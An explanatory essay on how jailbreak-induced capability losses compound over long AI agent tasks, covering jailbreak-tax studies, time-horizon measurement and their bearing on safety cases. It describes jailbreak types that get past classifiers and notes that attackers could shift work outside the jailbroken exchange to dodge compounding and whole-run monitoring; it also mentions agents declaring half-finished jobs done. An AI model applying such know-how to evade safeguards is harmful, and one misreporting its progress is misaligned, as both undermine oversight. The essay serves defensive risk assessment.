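# How small capability losses per step add up in long AI misuse tasks

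## The question and the terms it needs

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks also reduce the model's capability, so it gives wrong answers more often than it would on an ordinary request. This loss may be modest on a single question, but its effect on a long task with many steps is harder to determine.

How much a small loss per step matters depends on whether the model can correct its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right in normal use and 81% after a jailbreak, on a ten-step task that one wrong step ruins. Multiplying the chances gives the model a 35% chance of finishing the task in normal use and a 12% chance after the jailbreak, so a loss of one tenth per step becomes a loss of about two thirds over the whole task. If the model instead detects every wrong step and repeats it until it is right, it finishes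 the task in both cases, needing on average a little over twelve step attempts in total after the jailbreak, compared with a little over eleven in normal use.

Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Working out where requires a few terms, and researchers use some of them in more than one sense.

### Jailbreaks, agents and steps

Developers usually train a model to decline harmful requests, and some add classifiers, separate models that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak has to get past whichever of these protections are in place. The misuse that worries developers includes breaking into computer networks, fraud, and help with developing weapons. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One good answer rarely completes such a project, so question-and-answer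 tests alone don't establish how much a jailbroken model would help with it.

An AI agent is a model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or gives up. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the agent from its harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and handles retries. The distinction is useful here because a jailbreak acts on the model. A retry rule in the harness works as before, although it still needs a signal that a step went wrong.

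Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions with the environment that the task requires in sequence. A long-horizon task requires many. The horizon is a property of the task and doesn't depend on how much text a model can take in at once. The nonprofit evaluator METR, on its measurements page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, adds the condition that the work must not split trivially into independent pieces. By that standard, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

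Losses can compound only when later parts of a task depend on earlier ones, and this condition matters for misuse as well. Someone who has a model write a thousand separate fraudulent messages is repeating a short task. If a jailbreak makes a tenth of the messages unusable, that person loses about a tenth of the output, and the losses don't compound.

A step is a part of a task that can succeed or fail by itself. The step success rate, written *p*, is the probability that the agent gets a step right, given that it got the earlier steps right. Whole-task success, written *S*, is the probability that the agent completes the entire task. The modeller chooses how finely to divide a task into steps, and *p* must change with that choice. For example, ten steps at 90% give the same overall chance of success as five steps at 81%, or twenty at about 95%.

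Applying a loss measured on exam questions to a workflow causes trouble because the result depends heavily on how many question-sized steps the workflow contains. With a loss of 10% per question, a jailbroken agent keeps 59% of its normal chance of finishing a workflow of five such steps that must all succeed, and 12% if there are twenty. It is not obvious how to count these steps in a network intrusion or a laboratory project.

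### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy is how often a model answers correctly without safeguards. It is hard to measure on harmful requests, because judging a weapon design takes expertise and a safeguarded model won't give a normal answer for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem mostly by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers. They then jailbroke those models and compared their accuracy with the original model's.

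The tax measures lost performance as a share of the baseline rather than in percentage points. A fall from 90% to 81% is a nine-point loss and a tax of 10%, while a fall from 45% to 36% is also a nine-point loss but a tax of 20%. For Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, Zhu and colleagues report an average loss of 20.4 points, or 33.1% of baseline performance. The share is more useful for long tasks because, when every step must succeed, the fractions of performance that the agent keeps at each step can be multiplied together, unlike losses in points.

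Nikolić and colleagues calculate jailbroken accuracy only over the prompts that the model answers, so refusals don't count as errors. For example, a jailbreak might get a model with 90% baseline accuracy to answer half the prompts, with 81% of those answers correct. The jailbreak tax would be 10%, even though only about 40% of all prompts produced a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all the questions in the test, so a refusal would count against the model just as a mistake does. Two figures both called a jailbreak tax may therefore measure slightly different things.

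In a long task, the person misusing the model can see a refusal at once and respond to it, but a wrong answer that looks right can carry into later steps before anything visibly fails.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how much work an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time that skilled people typically need. The task horizon of Chen and colleagues counts steps instead of human time.

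To measure an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the human time. The agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the same curve gives an 80% horizon. Neither horizon measures how long the agent itself works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

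The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news account of that update, Faisal (2026) reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Citing The Information, Faisal also reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no success rate for those tasks, so the working week is only a rough guide to the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

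The estimated length of the time horizon is less reliable than its estimated growth rate. Faisal notes that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

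*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason not to treat human hours as a count of steps. Fithian reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of its human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and climbed after that, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who assumed that each extra hour adds the same number of equally risky steps would not predict this pattern.

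The 50% in a time horizon is an average over tasks, and an agent's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded on every try for around a third, failed on every try for around another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Persistent failure means failing a task on every try, so trying again won't help. An average success rate doesn't show how much of the failure is persistent.

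METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most real work, and they are scored automatically. Some involve cybersecurity, so the tasks are more relevant to network intrusion than to fraud or laboratory work. They measure what an agent can do in normal use, so they don't show how much of its time horizon would remain after a jailbreak.

### Why the answer matters

Before releasing a model, a developer may write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough to deploy. The developer might include the jailbreak tax in that argument, reasoning that an attacker who gets past the safeguards is left with a weaker model, which will probably fail at some step because dangerous workflows are long. In the ten-step calculation above, the tax removes about two thirds of the successful attempts. A developer who believed this reasoning might accept a safeguard that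 lets more attacks through.

If agents repair most of their errors, that margin of safety is largely imaginary. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommend that risk assessments not assume a jailbroken model is weaker unless someone has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. This rule is cautious, and it leaves open that the loss on long tasks could be large for some combinations. A developer who ignored a real loss would overestimate what attackers can do and might restrict a useful model for little benefit. That would probably do less harm than releasing a dangerous model because of a protection that doesn't exist.

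Even if the margin is real, the speed of progress limits how useful it could be. If a jailbreak halved an agent's time horizon, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a new model with the same handicap would match the original agent's full horizon within four months.

### Two expectations

Small losses per step may multiply over a long task. When the parts of a workflow depend on each other, the agent has to get every step right, and a jailbreak makes each step less likely to succeed. A loss that looks harmless on an exam could then make most attempts at a long task fail. Agents have trouble with long tasks even without a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues describe models that solve very hard problems in one go but, over hours of work, lose track of earlier decisions, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal. Zhu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks could make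 this worse, because coping with a complicated jailbreak may use up capacity that the model needs for reasoning, and small errors may then compound from step to step. They did not test this mechanism directly.

One might instead expect capable agents to repair the losses. When a program won't run, a good agent reads the error message and fixes the code. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. For an agent like that, a lower step success rate means some extra tries, which often take little time or compute. Mistakes may even matter less in a long task, where the agent can correct them, than on an exam question that allows only one answer.

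Both expectations can be right, but about different tasks. Which one holds depends largely on whether errors become visible in time, whether a second try has a real chance of going better than the first, and what the jailbreak damages. An agent that makes more mistakes but still catches them may lose only a little time. If the jailbreak also makes the agent worse at noticing its mistakes, the agent has more to repair and is less able to make the repairs that the optimistic calculation relies on.

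## How much capability is lost on single tasks

Any estimate of the capability lost over a long task starts from the loss on a single task. Published figures for that loss range from zero to more than 90%, and much of the variation comes from the choice of jailbreak. It is less clear whether the choice of model also matters, because the two main studies found opposite results.

### The earlier picture

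Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions in three ways. They instructed Llama 3.1, a family of Meta models that anyone can download and modify, not to answer questions on a subject, or trained it to refuse them. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model from Anthropic, they triggered its existing safeguards by rewording school maths problems to be about things like bombs and drug trafficking until the model refused them. The arithmetic stayed the same. Strange wording could itself cause mistakes, so they also made a version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

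The study tested eight jailbreaks, mainly on 1,000 biosecurity questions and 1,000 school maths problems. The middle-sized Llama model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), normally solved 93.9% of the maths problems. One jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, leaving fewer than one answer in ten correct. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy on the same problems, or didn't reduce it at all. One of them simply cancelled the instruction to refuse, and the model regained its full accuracy. The instruction therefore hadn't damaged the model, and the losses with other jailbreaks came from the jailbreaks themselves.

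A jailbreak with a high success rate doesn't necessarily leave the model useful. Some pairs of jailbreaks got answers about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Evaluations that count any answer as a success miss this loss. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates successful answers from irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect ones, and attributes the overcounting of successes to increasingly sophisticated jailbreaks that add noise to the answers. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) broke answers into ordered steps, checked whether they were correct, and found that many supposed successes were invalid.

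Harder questions didn't bring larger losses in the Llama tests. The most damaging jailbreak removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition maths, but it removed even more on school problems. For most jailbreaks, the loss was also about the same whether the model had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. In 2025 one could reasonably have concluded that each jailbreak caused its own characteristic loss, more or less regardless of the model.

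### Smaller losses in stronger models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues published results for 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They used five Claude models, ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before it answers. The questions were harmless and came from five multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, WMDP Bio tests knowledge that could bear on biological weapons, and VCT Text covers virology. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the error in a faulty laboratory protocol, and CloningScenarios tests whether it can plan experiments in molecular cloning, the copying of pieces of DNA.

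The table gives accuracy for the weakest model and for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Jailbroken accuracy is the average over all 28 jailbreaks. The losses on single benchmarks are calculated from these accuracies.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
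| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |
| Average loss | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

The models in between fit the trend. The same calculation gives average losses of 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without the extra thinking.

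CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two thirds of Opus's average loss at maximum thinking, and without it the average falls from 7.7% to 3.5%. The benchmark seems to have only about 33 questions, because all the normal scores on it are multiples of 1/33. Opus's normal score would then be 32 right answers. If it had got 30 right, its loss would have been 19% rather than 25%. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because the average jailbreak led to about eight more wrong answers.

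The loss depends partly on how much extra thinking helps the model when it isn't jailbroken. On CloningScenarios, extra thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal score from 75.8% to 97.0% and its jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the jailbreak tax went up even though the jailbroken model got better. For someone trying to misuse the model, the jailbroken score matters more than the tax.

Capability loss also varies widely between jailbreaks, so an average loss of 7.7% doesn't mean that a typical jailbreak causes a 7.7% loss. For each model, some jailbreaks cause almost no loss, and the loss rises steeply across the rest. More jailbreaks cause little loss in more capable models, but a few caused large losses in every model.

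### Why model size mattered in only one study

The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguise the text, so the model has to recover the question before it can answer. Weaker models often fail to recover it. In transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, success at recovering the text correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read disguised text that Haiku 4.5 could not. If recovering the question is the main obstacle, models that are better at it lose less capability.

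In the tests by Nikolić and colleagues, the jailbreaks that reduced capability most had another AI model rewrite the request. If the rewrite drops or blurs a number, even a large model lacks information it needs. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model not to change the question itself. That model may not always have complied, and the material it added around the question may have been distracting.

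The Llama models differed less in ability than in size. The largest solved 95.1% of the school maths problems in normal use, only slightly more than the mid-sized one, while the smallest solved 82.1%. Llama 3.1 also predates models trained to reason at length before answering.

Disguised text can't fully explain this, however. Zhu and colleagues found that the tax from jailbreaks based on role-play or injected instructions also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% in the stronger models. Greater capability seems to reduce the tax from several kinds of jailbreak, at least above a certain level. Running the rewriting jailbreaks on the newer Claude models would be a good test of this, but no one seems to have published one.

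### Reasoning, recall and the length of the input

Zhu and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by how much reasoning they demand. For each, they compared a model's normal accuracy when it answered straight away with its accuracy under the best prompt that let it reason first. On average, reasoning added 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, about 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT Text, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but only 12.0% on WMDP Bio.

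A jailbreak may impair recall less than reasoning because recall takes little work. Once a model has understood the question, it can either recall the answer or it can't. Reasoning needs more of the capacity that Zhu and colleagues suggest the jailbreak uses up. They also cite an experiment by Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), in which models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned poorly in it.

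The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. It comes from five benchmarks that differ in many other ways, and Zhu and colleagues call it suggestive. Haiku 4.5's losses didn't follow the pattern, probably because it so often failed before it could start reasoning. The results for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking don't fit neatly either. Reasoning added 33 points to its normal accuracy on both GPQA Diamond and CloningScenarios, yet it lost 6% on one and 25% on the other. The small number of cloning questions may explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

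Accuracy may also fall because jailbreaks lengthen the input. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that ranking them by added text and by lost accuracy gave the same order. This held both for jailbreaks that disguise the text and for those that don't. After accounting for length, Zhu and colleagues found that how unusual the text looked made no measurable difference.

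This could help explain the result on CloningScenarios, where the questions are already long. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there, compared with roughly 1,300 to 2,200 on the other benchmarks. Responses also had a limit of 16,384 tokens, so a model might sometimes have run out of room before it finished working out the question. Within CloningScenarios, though, length predicted the loss less well, with a correlation of only 0.41. Zhu and colleagues think this is because nearly all the inputs were already so long that adding more made little difference.

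Longer jailbreaks also tend to be more elaborate, and the study didn't vary length on its own, so we can't tell from the correlation whether length or complexity reduces capability. If length does, a model should lose more capability on a task that involves reading a lot of disguised material than on a short exam question.

### What the tests leave out

Multiple-choice questions make losses look smaller than they are, because a model that has lost track of the question can still guess correctly. WMDP Bio offers four options, so pure guessing scores about 25%. If Haiku 4.5 guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, its fall from 82.2% to 55.1% means that the share of questions it knew fell from 76% to 40%, a loss of 47% instead of 33%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss from 2.3% to 3.2%. Five of the ten prompts that Zhu and colleagues used also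 gave the model the answer options in plain text after it had reasoned about the jailbroken question, so a model that hadn't understood the question could still pick a plausible option.

Steps in a real project are rarely multiple-choice. Laurent and colleagues built harder versions of several laboratory benchmarks, with open answers and more realistic materials. The cloning tasks, for example, require a complete experimental design. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older versions, depending on the model. This suggests that even the normal scores in the table overstate how well these models would do at practical work, though the drop isn't a jailbreak tax, since no jailbreaks were used.

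Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models by changing the models' parameters instead of using jailbreak prompts. Accuracy on WMDP Bio, a multiple-choice test, barely changed. But Llama models that had lost their safeguards through further training typically scored 10 to 30 points lower for the quality of their written answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, as judged by another AI model. The gap was smaller in larger models. Editing the parameters directly, without further training, left quality almost unchanged.

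This is the nearest thing to evidence from other model families, and it is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that stronger models lose less capability. However, it tests a different way of removing safeguards. Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold outside the Claude family, but nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on another developer's models.

Faced with a truly harmful request, a model might also hedge, leave out details or deliberately give a poor answer, and tests on harmless questions miss these losses. The models in the Claude study had no reason to refuse a question about cloning DNA, so the results mainly measure the burden of dealing with the jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses they measured carry over to harmful requests. Nikolić and colleagues came closer to the real situation because their models did treat the questions as forbidden,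 but school maths is very different from weapons work. They suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safeguards, so that the researchers can measure the loss on harmful tasks directly.

An ordinary attacker would probably lose more capability than reported, because Zhu and colleagues tried all ten prompts for each jailbreak and benchmark and reported the best score. They chose the normal accuracy score the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker without the answer key would have to find out which prompt works. No prompt was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and using a single prompt throughout would have lowered the scores by several points on most jailbreaks. The best of ten scores also includes some luck, especially on a small benchmark. With 33 questions, a score of 73% has a standard error of about 8 points.

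Reporting the best score makes sense, though, because Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how much capability a skilled attacker could keep, and such an attacker would tune the prompt.

### The advice on safety cases

Zhu and colleagues advise that safety cases shouldn't count on a jailbreak making the model weaker. The strongest attack in the study supports this advice better than the average loss does, because attackers can choose their jailbreak. That attack got past the classifiers that Anthropic now deploys, and it barely lowered Opus 4.6's scores on these benchmarks at maximum thinking. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past those classifiers, so the average includes many attacks that would be of little use against a protected model.

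Zhu and colleagues do report much larger losses in a preliminary experiment with an agent, and their advice allows a developer to argue from a loss it has measured on the task in question. But the developer can only test the jailbreaks it knows about, and the argument would fail as soon as someone found a working jailbreak that reduced capability less.

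## What the loss does when every step must succeed

If an agent gets each of *n* steps right with the same probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, whole-task success is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

S = pⁿ

Engineers call this a series system. If a jailbreak removes a share *d* of the step success rate at every step, the rate falls to p(1 − d), and whole-task success becomes

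S′ = pⁿ × (1 − d)ⁿ

The loss therefore multiplies whole-task success by (1 − d)ⁿ, however good the agent was to begin with.

The table applies this factor to two losses that Zhu and colleagues measured on Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking: 2% under the strongest attack and 7.7% on average over 28 jailbreaks. The middle column matches the 32 steps of a simulated network attack. Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used this simulation in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

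| Loss per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 7.7% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |

An agent that normally finishes a 32-step task 80% of the time would finish it 42% of the time after the smaller loss and 6% of the time after the larger one. On a 100-step task, the larger loss would leave about one success for every 3,000 the agent would otherwise have had.

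Reliability engineers call the product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 flying bomb. By the usual account, the V-1's designers first assumed that the weapon was as reliable as its weakest part, so they kept improving the worst parts. It kept failing until the mathematician Erich Pieruschka pointed out that the reliabilities of all the parts multiply. A device with a hundred essential parts that each work 99% of the time works only 37% of the time, even though no part looks especially weak.

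Michael Kremer brought the rule into economics in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a firm's output depends on its workers' skill levels multiplied together, so small differences in skill produce large differences in output and wages. A skill level of 95% can mean that a worker ruins the product 5% of the time or always reduces its value by 5%, and expected output is the same either way. The second reading probably fits some kinds of misuse better, such as fraud, where a clumsy step may reduce the takings without ending the scheme.

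### From step success to task length

We rarely know how many steps a harmful workflow has. It is often easier to ask how long a task the agent can finish at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting pⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln s, so the longest such task has

H = ln s ÷ ln p

steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state this as their first proposition. They define the horizon as the first step at which success drops below *s*, so they round the result up. An agent with a 90% step success rate has a 50% horizon of 6.6 steps, which means that its chance of success falls below one half at the seventh step. At 99% the horizon is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693.

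To double its horizon, the number of steps it can complete at a given overall success rate, an agent has to raise its per-step success rate from *p* to √*p*. Starting from 90%, three successive doublings require rates of 94.9%, 97.4% and 98.7%, which are gains of 4.9, 2.5 and 1.3 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that progress on short tests can seem to be slowing while the length of the tasks that models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

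A lower per-step success rate, *p*, shortens the horizon, and squaring *p* halves it. An agent at 90% has to drop nine percentage points, to 81%, for its horizon to halve, but an agent at 98.7% has to drop only 1.3 points.

In general, a fall from *p* to *p′* divides the horizon by

ln p′ ÷ ln p

This expression doesn't depend on the chosen success rate, so in this model the 50% and 80% horizons shrink by the same factor. It doesn't depend on the size of a step either. Cutting every step in half replaces both per-step success rates with their square roots, which halves both logarithms and leaves their ratio unchanged. There is therefore no need to count steps, as long as someone has measured both rates on similar work.

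When errors are rare, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so the horizon shrinks by a factor of roughly the new error rate divided by the old one. If an agent goes from one error in a hundred steps to three, it keeps about a third of its horizon.

This has an odd consequence for the jailbreak tax. The next table gives 50% horizons, in steps, for agents that differ in quality but have the same relative loss at each step.

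| Normal step success | Normal horizon | After a 2% loss | After a 7.7% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 69 | 23 | 7.7 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 33 | 8.5 |
| 100% | no limit | 34 | 8.7 |

A fixed tax removes a larger share of a better agent's horizon. An agent that never made a mistake in normal use would have a horizon of only about 34 steps if a jailbreak made it fail 2% of the time at each step. But it seems unlikely that a model reliable enough to do a thousand steps in a row would fail 2% of them because of a jailbreak it could otherwise cope with, and the tax tends to be smaller in stronger models. Stronger models will still lose a larger share of their horizon unless the tax falls as fast as their normal error rate.

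### Why points lost are a poor guide

Zhu and colleagues report two accuracy losses that are similar in percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average jailbreak lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 64.6% to 39.1%, a loss of 25.5 points. On CloningScenarios, it lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of 23.8 points. Haiku's loss is larger both in points and as a share of its normal accuracy.

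If each question were a step, however, the jailbreaks would shrink Haiku's horizon by a factor of 2.1 and Opus's by a factor of 10. They less than doubled Haiku's error rate, from 35% to 61%, but multiplied Opus's by nearly nine, from 3% to 27%. Opus's horizon would fall from 23 steps to 2.2, which is still longer than Haiku's, which would fall from 1.6 steps to 0.7.

The same calculation for all the models and benchmarks in the study gives the factors below. The benchmarks are ordered from left to right by how much reasoning helped, from least to most.

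| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT Text | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 10 | 1.7 |

On the three benchmarks where reasoning helped least, stronger models mostly did better on this measure as well. On the other two, the factor hardly changed between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without extra thinking, even though the jailbreak tax fell from 39% to 17% on GPQA Diamond and from 31% to 17% on CloningScenarios. The jailbreaks added fewer errors to the stronger models, but those models also made fewer errors to begin with. So although stronger models lose less capability on single questions, they may not on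 long tasks that demand a lot of reasoning.

The factor of 10 is less reliable than the rest, because on a test as small as CloningScenarios, Opus's normal score corresponds to a single wrong answer. With two wrong answers the factor would have been 5, and with none it would have been infinite. Any horizon calculated from a score near 100% has this weakness, because it depends on a handful of errors, which may come from bad luck or a faulty answer key.

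Accuracy on a benchmark also isn't a step success rate. If it were, Haiku's normal score on GPQA Diamond would mean that it usually fails within two steps, but agents built on much weaker models do better than that. Exam writers pick hard questions, whereas most steps in a real workflow are routine. Exam questions also don't build on each other, and an exam tests the model without most of the software, or harness, that would surround it in an agent. Chen and colleagues found that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does.

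To estimate how much the horizon shrinks, we would need to know how many errors a jailbreak adds to easy steps, which the exam results don't establish. If it multiplies the error rate by about the same number on easy steps as on hard ones, the factors in the table are a fair guide. If it instead adds roughly the same number of errors to both, for example because the model sometimes misreads disguised text on any topic, the error rate on routine steps would rise by a much larger factor and the horizon would shrink by more than the table shows. A jailbreak might also hardly affect easy steps at all.

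### What a loss is worth in months

Horizons have been growing exponentially, so we can express a loss as a delay. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a loss sets an agent back by

T × log₂(ln p′ ÷ ln p)

months. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has published figures that suit this calculation, although they don't involve a jailbreak. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Kimi blog. Anyone can download this model, and Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%.

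If every task in the test were one step of a longer attack, a fall of 9.5 points from such a high score would shrink the horizon by a factor of 2.1. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, so that reduction would equal just under four months of progress.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot's 90.5% score counts a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If both versions had three attempts, and each attempt had an independent chance of success, the single-attempt rates would be about 54% and 43%. The factor would then be only 1.4, and the delay would be less than two months. If instead the model fails the same tasks every time, extra attempts add nothing, and the factor remains 2.1. The true factor is probably somewhere in between.

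METR's doubling time may also be the wrong one to use here. Kimi K3, the previous model, came out in July 2026 and solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's test. By the same formula, going from 33.3% to 90.5% multiplies the horizon by 11, and the data cuts reduced that gain to a factor of 5. If progress on this kind of work continued at the pace of the three months between the two models, Moonshot would make up the loss in about one month. Two models and one in-house test are too little to extrapolate from, but the example shows how much the estimate in months depends on the trend chosen.

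### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

The best-known application of this formula to language models is a 2023 argument by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making a correct answer impossible. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

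The standard reply to LeCun's argument is that the algebra is right but the assumptions are wrong. Most tokens matter little, and many wordings of an answer are correct. A model can also notice a slip and correct it a few lines later. Sinha and colleagues found a counterexample to the argument. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as words from the list came up. Each step took one lookup and one addition. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps when it had to answer straight away. R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, completed more than 100. Writing out the reasoning takes many more tokens, so by LeCun's argument it should have made R1 less accurate.

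On the same kind of task, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one response and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If these are 50% horizons, the series model implies per-step success rates of about 99.97% and 99.84%. A difference of about 0.13 percentage points per step would then account for a roughly fivefold difference in task length.

The reply works well against a claim about tokens but less well against one about workflows, because some workflow steps are essential and hard to undo. Whether the series model describes a particular workflow still depends on the same four assumptions.

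The model assumes that errors are never corrected. In practice, an agent can often notice an error and try again, so dropping this assumption may change the result more than dropping any other.

It also assumes that all steps are equally risky. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the later steps in the simulated network attack take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge than the earlier ones. When steps differ, the chance of finishing the whole task is the product of their separate success rates, and using the average rate overstates it. For example, nine steps at 99% and one at 50% give a 46% chance of finishing, while ten steps at their average rate of 94.1% would give 54%. The risk may also change just because the task has been going on for a long time. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as their task went on.

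The third assumption is that the jailbreak causes a loss at every step. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent given an instruction in cipher decoded it once and then worked in plain text, unless they made it keep using the cipher. If only *k* steps suffer, the loss multiplies the chance of success by (1 − d)ᵏ, however long the task is. A 7.7% loss at eight steps out of 32 would leave the agent with 53% of its normal chance of finishing, compared with 8% if every step suffered. A loss at only the first step would leave it with 92%. An attacker who can move most of the work out of the jailbroken part of the conversation would therefore avoid most of the compounding, although safeguards that watch the whole run might make this difficult.

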